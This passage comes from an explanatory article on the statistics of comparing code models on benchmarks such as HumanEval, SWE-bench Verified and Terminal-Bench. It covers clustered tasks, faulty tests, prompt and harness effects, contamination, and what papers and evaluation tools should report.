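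|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 | 99% |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9 | 92% |
| 20 | 5 | 6.6 | 69% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 51% |

With ten problems per template, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74, or 7.7, so the 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. The usual interval stays about as wide as before because its formula doesn't depend on where the problems came from.

SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from 12 code repositories. Tasks from the same repository are much less alike than tasks from the same template, and Qiu estimates ρ at about 0.037. The standard deviation of a score was 7.1 points with 40 random tasks and 9.0 points with 20 tasks from each of two repositories, so the 40 tasks from two repositories were worth about 26 random ones.

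A small ρ still matters when the groups are large. If the tasks were split evenly among the 12 repositories, each would have about 42, and the design effect would be 2.5. For a claim about how well an agent works on other repositories, the standard error of a full SWE-bench Verified score would then be about 1.6 times what the usual formula gives. The real repositories differ greatly in size, which makes the design effect larger.

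Before an evaluation, evaluators can address this problem by spreading the tasks over as many sources as possible. Afterwards, they can multiply the width of the interval by the square root of the design effect, which Qiu found restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for pass@1. They can estimate ρ from other systems' published results, and three earlier submissions were nearly as good as ten. Estimating ρ from the evaluation itself works badly with few sources. With two repositories, a bootstrap that resampled whole repositories covered the true score only 53% of the time.

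#### Clusters in a comparison

When two models are compared, ρ applies to the differences between their results and can vary a lot from pair to pair. Kotawala grouped the MMLU-Pro questions by their 14 subjects, with about 859 questions each. For the typical pair of neighbouring models, ρ was only 0.001, which still gives a design effect of 1.9. The models in fourth and fifth place were 6.6 points apart, and ρ was 0.036 because the gap came mainly from a few subjects. Accounting for this grouping raised the number of questions needed to detect that gap from 432 to 13,621, more than the benchmark has. It also raised the number of unresolved gaps among the nine pairs from four to six.

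These counts depend on how the questions are grouped. Splitting each subject in half left five pairs unresolved, and grouping by difficulty left all nine unresolved. The difficulty result is a poor reason to distrust the rankings. Qiu shows with MATH-500 that the formula also fits when groups merely differ in difficulty or topic, and that the extra variance disappears if every version of the test has the same mix. A new MMLU-Pro would presumably have a similar mix of easy and hard questions. Grouping by subject makes sense only for claims that extend beyond the 14 subjects tested.

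#### HumanEval in 18 languages

The MultiPL-E benchmark translates HumanEval and MBPP into 18 programming languages. HumanEval's 164 problems alone would give 2,952 tasks, but these would not be independent, because a model that misunderstands a problem in Python will often misunderstand it in Java too. The usual formula assumes independence, so its standard error of 0.9 points for a model that solves half the tasks would be too small.

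The closest measurement comes from MGSM, which consists of 250 mathematics problems in ten human languages. Miller found a standard error of 1.62 points when accounting for the shared problems and 0.86 when ignoring them. This implies a ρ of about 0.28. Nobody can assume the same value for code, so the table also uses the 0.74 from GSM-Symbolic:

| Languages | Tasks | Equivalent independent problems if ρ = 0.28 | Equivalent independent problems if ρ = 0.74 |
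|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 164 | 164 | 164 |
| 5 | 820 | 390 | 210 |
| 18 | 2,952 | 510 | 220 |

The equivalent number can't exceed 164/ρ, however many languages one adds. That limit is about 590 in the first case and 220 in the second. To compare two models, a researcher should average each model's results on each problem over the languages and then test the 164 differences between the models, as with repeated answers to one problem.

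### When the tests are wrong

Too few tests let some faulty programs pass, and badly chosen tests fail some correct ones. Either error can favour one model, and repeated runs do not average out this bias because the same tests grade every run.

Liu and colleagues built HumanEval+ to catch faulty programs. For each problem, they showed ChatGPT the reference solution, asked for about 30 difficult inputs, and automatically altered these to produce around 1,000 more. A program must match the reference solution's output on every valid test input. The added inputs raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764.

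One of the programs it caught was ChatGPT's answer to a problem that requires returning the common elements of two lists in sorted order. The program had passed all the original tests, even though it sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, which does not preserve order.

They also found faults in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions. One solution was supposed to recognise valid dates but rejected 31 December because of a missing pair of brackets, and no original test revealed the mistake.

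The greedy scores of the strongest models fell by seven to 20 problems:

| Model | Solved on HumanEval | Solved on HumanEval+ | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 145 (88.4%) | 125 (76.2%) | 20 |
| ChatGPT | 120 (73.2%) | 104 (63.4%) | 16 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 120 (73.2%) | 106 (64.6%) | 14 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 117 (71.3%) | 110 (67.1%) | 7 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 85 (51.8%) | 70 (42.7%) | 15 |

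The reductions of "up-to 19.3-28.9%" in the paper's abstract are relative to the original scores and cover several values of k. For greedy decoding, the largest relative drop is 23.1%, for InCoder-6.7B, which went from solving 26 problems to solving 20, a drop of 3.7 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues also conclude that weak tests had put models in the wrong order. Phind-CodeLlama trailed ChatGPT by three problems on HumanEval but leads it by six on HumanEval+. WizardCoder-CodeLlama was tied with ChatGPT on HumanEval and leads it by two on HumanEval+. In two other reversals, among much weaker models, the new lead is a single problem. None of these differences is good evidence about which model is better. Two typical models with scores like Phind-CodeLlama's and ChatGPT's disagree on about 37 problems, and a significant lead would have to be more than twice Phind-CodeLlama's. The fall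 in each model's score is much firmer evidence that the original tests were weak, because the same programs were run on both sets of tests.

#### Tests that reject correct programs

SWE-bench Verified has had the opposite problem. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

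- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One imports a function called get_annotation, a name that the task description never mentions, so a correct solution with a different name fails.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for things that the description didn't ask for. One description covers a single bug, but the tests come from a code change that fixed three.
- The other seven had various other faults.

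OpenAI audited only tasks that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500. If all 82 were impossible, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

Faulty tests may distort scores more than rankings. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After repairs, scores rose by as much as 12 points, but the rankings of 19 agents before and after had a correlation of 0.958. This suggests that large gaps between agents are fairly reliable, but closely ranked agents could still have changed order. The correlation would be the same if 12 of the 19 agents had each moved two places.

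Terminal-Bench now uses version numbers to show how a repair affects old results. If the first number changes, everyone must rerun their agents; if the second changes, regrading the saved answers is enough; if the third changes, the old scores still hold.

A researcher comparing two models can also check the grading by hand. In Case 1, A and B have different results on only 24 problems, and reading both programs for each takes a few hours. This would not find every error, because weak tests may also have passed a faulty program on some of the 125 problems that both models appear to solve.

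### When the conditions differ

A standard error measures how much a score varies under fixed conditions. If one model has a better prompt or more memory, its score shifts every time, and a significance test cannot distinguish that shift from a difference in ability.

Suppose two equally good models disagree on 10% of HumanEval problems, and one gets a prompt that raises its score by five points. With one answer per problem, the difference is significant about half the time. With ten answers per problem and 1 point of data noise in the difference, it is significant about 98% of the time. The extra answers make it more likely that a reader will wrongly conclude one model is better, because they measure the prompt's effect more precisely.

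#### Prompts and answer extraction

On HumanEval+, Jadhav and colleagues tried 27 prompts that differed in the answer format, the role they gave the model and the urgency of the request. The gap between the best and worst prompt was 6.1 points for GPT-4.1, 6.7 for GPT-4.1-mini, 12.8 for GPT-4o, 14.6 for GPT-4o-mini and 31.7 for o3-mini. Some of this is noise. If any two of 27 equally good prompts gave different results on 10% of the problems, the best and worst would typically be about seven points apart. The gaps for the two GPT-4.1 models are therefore no evidence that wording affects their scores, but the gaps for the other three models are too large for such noise to explain.

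Giving both models the same prompt doesn't establish which is better, because their order can change with the prompt. With no special instructions, GPT-4o-mini scored 73.8% and o3-mini 59.8%. Averaged over the prompts that asked for JSON, o3-mini scored 88.6% and GPT-4o-mini 75.4%. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that a required format helps o3-mini because the model reasons separately before it writes its answer. Trouble extracting the code from o3-mini's free-form answers could produce the same pattern.

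Errors in extracting code from a model's answers can drastically lower its score. When a model puts code inside JSON, it may write line breaks in a form that the evaluation software reads as ordinary characters. If the software doesn't correct for this, almost every program fails. A sudden, very low score is a reason to read the raw answers before testing whether the difference is significant.

#### Harnesses and computing resources

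For agents, the program around the model has a similar influence. *Lita* compares the Lita agent with OpenHands, a widely used alternative, on HumanEval. With GPT-4.1 and a single turn, OpenHands scored 94.5% and Lita 84.8%, a gap of 16 problems. With up to 30 turns, Lita scored 98.2% and OpenHands 93.9%.

The effects on harder benchmarks are as large or larger. *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) cites differences of four to ten points between standard and custom harnesses for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports that one set of harness changes raised the number of tasks solved from 43 to 72 on a 169-task subset of that benchmark, a gain of 17 points. Even one evaluator's scores may not be comparable over time, since Epoch AI substantially upgraded its SWE-bench Verified harness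 in February 2026.

Time and memory limits can affect scores because agents install software and run programs as they work. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* describes experiments at Anthropic in which scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by six points, or about five of the 89 tasks, between the most and least generous resource settings (p < 0.01). According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, Anthropic's set-up treated the benchmark's stated resources for each task as both a guaranteed minimum and a hard limit, which leaves no room for brief peaks in demand.

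The maintainers of Terminal-Bench set the resource limits for version 4.0 with the same experimental method. They ran the tasks with far more resources than necessary, then chose a level that no longer affected the scores. This method can't remove every difference. For example, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 still sometimes hit its output length limit, and the maintainers had not enabled a higher limit that might have helped.

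#### Contamination

A model that saw a benchmark's solutions during training has an advantage on that benchmark even if it is no better at new problems. To check for such exposure, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each SWE-bench Verified task for up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for some tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash needed only the task's identifier.

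GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning mentioned the release in which the developers had added a parameter that the tests require but the description doesn't clearly ask for. OpenAI does not estimate how many of the 31 successes came from memory. But 31 tasks equal 6.2 points, and a gap of about 3.7 points between typical models is significant on this benchmark, so contamination alone could produce a significant lead.

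The usual remedy is to test on unpublished problems, or on problems that appeared after both models' training data was collected. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where the same search found fewer and milder cases. HumanEval's solutions have been public since 2021, so almost any current model may have seen them. When a researcher compares a model with its own fine-tuned version, much of the advantage from memorisation cancels because both start with whatever the original model memorised. It doesn't cancel if the fine-tuning data contain HumanEval problems or close copies, so those data are the first thing to check when fine-tuning appears to bring a large gain.

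## Reporting a comparison so that others can judge it

Readers need more than two pass@1 percentages to apply the tests and corrections described so far, because the same six-problem gap has a p-value of 0.31 in Case 1 and 0.031 in Case 2. A paper can report the numbers that distinguish the two cases in one line.

### What to report

| Item | In Case 1 | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
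| Benchmark, version and number of problems | HumanEval, original tests, 164 | Convert points to problems |
| Problems each model solved | 140 and 134 | Put an interval around either score |
| Problems only one model solved | 15 and 9 | Repeat the paired test |
| Prompt, harness and decoding settings | Same prompt and harness, greedy | Check that the conditions match |
| Answers per problem | 1 | Tell a single run from an average |
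| Lead with its paired 95% interval | 3.7 points (−2.2 to +9.5) | See which true leads remain plausible |
| Test and p-value | Mid-p McNemar, 0.23 | Check the calculation |
| Number of comparisons tried | 1 | Correct for selection |
| Result on every problem | A file of 328 passes and failures | Run any other analysis |

The two discordant counts give readers the most information for the space they take. With these counts and the number of problems, readers can calculate the lead, its interval and the p-value from any version of the test. A crowded results table could show the counts in parentheses after the lead, as in "+6 (15–9)".

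When each model answers every problem several times, these counts are no longer defined. The researcher should instead report the number of answers per problem and the standard error of the mean of the 164 paired differences, and state which kinds of noise that standard error includes.

A reader who has the result on every problem can also group related problems, drop faulty ones or compare A with a later model. Wang asks leaderboard maintainers to release these results, ideally with several answers per problem so that others can separate data noise from prediction noise.

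In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) recommends printing a benchmark's minimum detectable difference next to each claimed improvement. Anand's formula gives the smallest gap that would be significant, but it doesn't account for power. With 80% power and 24 discordant problems, the minimum detectable difference for Case 1 is about 8.2 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a true lead of 3.7 points.

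A full report of Case 1 takes four sentences:

> On HumanEval (164 problems, original tests), model A solved 140 problems (85.4%) and model B solved 134 (81.7%), with one greedy answer per problem and the same prompt and harness. A alone solved 15 problems and B alone solved nine, so A leads by 3.7 percentage points (paired 95% interval −2.2 to +9.5; mid-p McNemar test, p = 0.23). We made no other comparisons, and the supplementary file lists both models' results on every problem. These results do not establish which model is better.

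The last sentence matters because authors often write "A outperforms B" or "A and B perform equally well" in this situation. The interval supports neither claim, since it includes both a nine-point lead for A and a two-point lead for B.

### How often papers report these things

Several audits have counted how often papers report repeated runs or uncertainty. Ouyang and colleagues reviewed 76 code generation papers from 2022 and 2023. Of these, 16 dealt with randomness in model answers in their experiments, and another 11 only discussed it. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) found that 205 of 672 code benchmarks (30.5%) had no repeated experiments. The number with repeats rose from 31 in 2023 to 111 in 2025, but the total number of benchmarks also grew.

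Anand audited 227 papers that compare systems by having a language model grade the answers. About 70% reported the number of test items, and about 20% reported whether the evaluation was run more than once. Anand puts the share reporting any kind of uncertainty between 46% and 67%. Arawjo cites a much lower figure, 16%, for benchmark papers, but the two counts cover different kinds of papers, so they don't show a trend.

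None of these audits checks whether particular HumanEval claims hold up. Anand cites a 2026 analysis by The Machine Learning Society that compared published gaps on HumanEval and two other benchmarks with the noise, and found that many of the gaps were no larger than the noise.

Public score tables often leave out basic test conditions. On LLM Reference, a website that collects benchmark results, four neighbouring HumanEval entries score 90.1%, 89.9%, 89.6% and 89.0%, and the site lists the harness and the evaluator as "Not recorded". The highest and lowest scores differ by 1.1 points, or less than two problems, whereas telling two typical models apart at this level takes a gap of about eight problems. The entries may also come from different procedures, since 89.6% and 89.0% match 147 and 146 solved problems, but no whole number of problems gives 90.1% or 89.9%.

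### Small gaps in a paper that tests them

Tan, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Think Before You Code*, report much more. They tested Dual Reasoning, a prompt that makes a model check a task for offensive wording before it writes code. They added an instruction to each HumanEval problem to rename a parameter to an offensive word. They used five words, which made 820 prompts, and did the same with MBPP.

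One study compared the Dual Reasoning prompt with three other prompts, and with a version of it without the worked example, on six models. It used McNemar's test for pass-or-fail measures and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for graded ones, along with paired bootstrap intervals and Holm's correction. It counted a difference as significant only if the corrected p-value was below 0.05 and the interval excluded zero.

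Of the 288 comparisons, 258 met both conditions. Each of the other 30 was either a difference in pass@1 or a comparison with the version without the example. Tan and colleagues attribute the small pass@1 differences to scores that were already close to the ceiling.

Their main table gives pass@1 to two decimal places without intervals, and the individual p-values are in a separate online archive. A reader who has only the paper therefore can't tell which 30 comparisons failed, but can convert the gaps to problems. Five prompts make up one problem, so a gap of 11 prompts is worth 2.2 problems:

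| Model and comparison | Pass@1 (%) | Gap (problems) | Gap needed if the five versions of a problem are independent | Gap needed if they always agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, Dual Reasoning against plain prompt | 95.98 and 94.63 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Dual Reasoning against safety reminder | 87.07 and 82.44 | 7.6 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Dual Reasoning against plain prompt | 87.07 and 71.83 | 25.0 | 4.5 | 10.1 |
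| CodeLlama 7B, Dual Reasoning against plain prompt | 32.07 and 23.17 | 14.6 | 5.0 | 11.2 |

The last two columns use Wang's rule for typical pairs, before any correction for multiple comparisons. The gain for GPT-5.4-mini is too small under either assumption, and the last two gains are large enough under both. Whether the gain in the second row is large enough depends on how similar the five versions are. They differ only in the offensive word, so they are unlikely to be independent. Tan and colleagues tested "at the item level", apparently counting each prompt as an item, which would repeat the pooling error.

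### Do single runs allow for generation noise?

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based 0-to-1 Software Generation*, asked seven models to build 94 command-line tools from scratch. Each model attempted every tool once with each of two agent frameworks. They used McNemar's test and bootstrap intervals to conclude that the ranking of the top models reflects ability "rather than sampling noise from the single generation runs".

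*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), by contrast, argues that a test on single runs of two methods correctly described those runs but could not establish that the methods differed, because there were too few runs to estimate how much each method varies.

That objection is too strict for a comparison of two fixed models on many tasks. Random variation in the models' answers differs from task to task, so it already adds to the spread of the paired differences. A paired test that uses the 94 tools as its units therefore accounts for both prediction noise and data noise, but not for a faulty server or anything else that shifts a whole run at once.

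The bigger problem with the claim by Hu, Wang and colleagues is that they don't state their units of analysis. The benchmark runs 50 tests for each way of using a tool, so one generated tool can produce hundreds of results, and they describe these results as independent. But 23.3% of attempts produced a tool that would not install, and every test of such a tool scores zero. Counting those zeros as separate evidence would make the p-value far too small. In the passage on significance, they also don't name the pairs of models they compared or say how many there were.

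If each of the 94 tools were scored only as pass or fail, two typical models with scores between 30% and 50% would need to differ by roughly ten points to be distinguished. Kimi-k2.5 leads MiniMax-M2.5 by 6.3 points with one framework and 12.1 with the other. Its lead is probably real, because the benchmark gives partial credit, which lowers the threshold, and Kimi-k2.5 came first both times. With the first framework, MiniMax-M2.5 leads GPT-5.4 by only 1.2 points, or about one tool, which is weak evidence for second place.

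### Saying which noise an interval covers

An error bar is easy to misread if its caption doesn't specify which kind of noise it covers. Wang says the confidence intervals in the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench 2.0 are incorrect because they cover only prediction noise, not data noise.

Leaving out data noise can make an interval much narrower. Suppose a model attempts each of 89 tasks five times, and its success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An interval for prediction noise alone is ±3.8 points, but one that also covers data noise is ±7.1. Wang also lists Terminal-Bench among the benchmarks whose maintainers release results for each question, so outsiders can calculate the data noise when a report omits it.

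Wang's website, All the Noises, has a table with columns for each model's total standard error and for the standard errors from data noise and prediction noise. On one benchmark, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning scores 77.1% over ten runs, with standard errors of 1.5 points in total, 1.3 from data noise and 0.7 from prediction noise. The squares of the last two add up to the square of the total. For Claude 3 Opus, which has only one run, the table gives only the total.

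### What evaluation tools calculate by default

Many researchers report whatever statistics their software prints. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, typically gives a score with its standard error, according to the institute's *Scoring Metrics*. Users can add a Wilson interval, which the documentation recommends for pass-or-fail results, or a standard error that accounts for groups of related problems.

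The built-in metrics don't include a paired test. The documentation instead suggests using intervals to decide whether two models' results overlap. At scores around 85% on HumanEval, that check requires a gap of 18 problems, while Wang's rule for a paired comparison requires nine.

When a model answers each problem several times, Inspect avoids the pooling error by first averaging the scores for each problem. If a user turns this step off, metrics with the default setting receive every answer as a separate result, and the error returns.

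When a user requests repeated answers, lm-evaluation-harness, another widely used tool, scores only the first unless the user chooses another method, such as the mean, according to its *Scoring & Metrics*. Someone who requests 64 answers per problem and changes nothing else therefore generates all 64 but gets a score based on only one per problem. A paper that reports "64 samples per problem" should also state how it combined them.

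NVIDIA's *Scoring*, part of the NeMo Evaluator documentation, describes a function that computes a 95% bootstrap interval for one model's pass@1. The software also sorts failures into categories such as timeouts, refusals, and empty or wrongly formatted answers. The number of failures in each category is worth reporting because it can show when a gap in pass@1 has little to do with programming. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, CodeGemma 7B's score fell from 28.05% to 4.27% with Dual Reasoning, a loss of 39 problems. They read the outputs and found that most contained no code to extract.

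Arawjo found no measure of uncertainty in two industry tools, Weave and promptfoo. Arawjo's own package, evalstats, takes a spreadsheet with one row for each problem and model and returns intervals for the paired differences between models, widened to account for the number of comparisons. It gives no statistics for fewer than 15 problems.

### One error bar per model

Leaderboards rank models in a list, so one error bar per model is the obvious format. It takes one column, while a table comparing every pair of 100 models would need 4,950 entries, which few readers want. The error bars show at a glance that the scores are uncertain. Each one also indicates how well that model would do on other problems of the same kind.

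Wang replies that significance is a property of a pair of models, so in general it can't be determined from a single number for each model. Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes, combines each model's results against all the others into one rating with an interval. CRUXEval compares every model with a fixed reference model. Wang points out that two models may be similar to each other but very different from the reference, in which case error bars based on the reference would be much too wide for comparing the two.

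Better error bars would not solve this. Take four models with equal HumanEval scores: A, its fine-tuned version A′, B, and its fine-tuned version B′. Suppose each model disagrees with its relative on six problems and with either model from the other family on 24. For two equally good models, the variance of the net difference, counted in problems, equals the number of problems on which they disagree. If each model had its own variance, those of A and A′ would have to add up to 6, and so would those of B and B′, for a total of 12. But those of A and B would have to add up to 24, and so would those of A′ and B′, for a total of 48, so no set of four error bars can be correct for all these pairs.

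In practice the conflict is often mild. Wang found that most pairs of models with similar scores have about the same paired standard error on a given benchmark. A leaderboard can therefore print how large the gap must be for a typical pair at each score level. For HumanEval, this is about 13 problems at 50% and nine at 85%. The main exception is closely related models such as A and A′, for which readers need the results on each problem.
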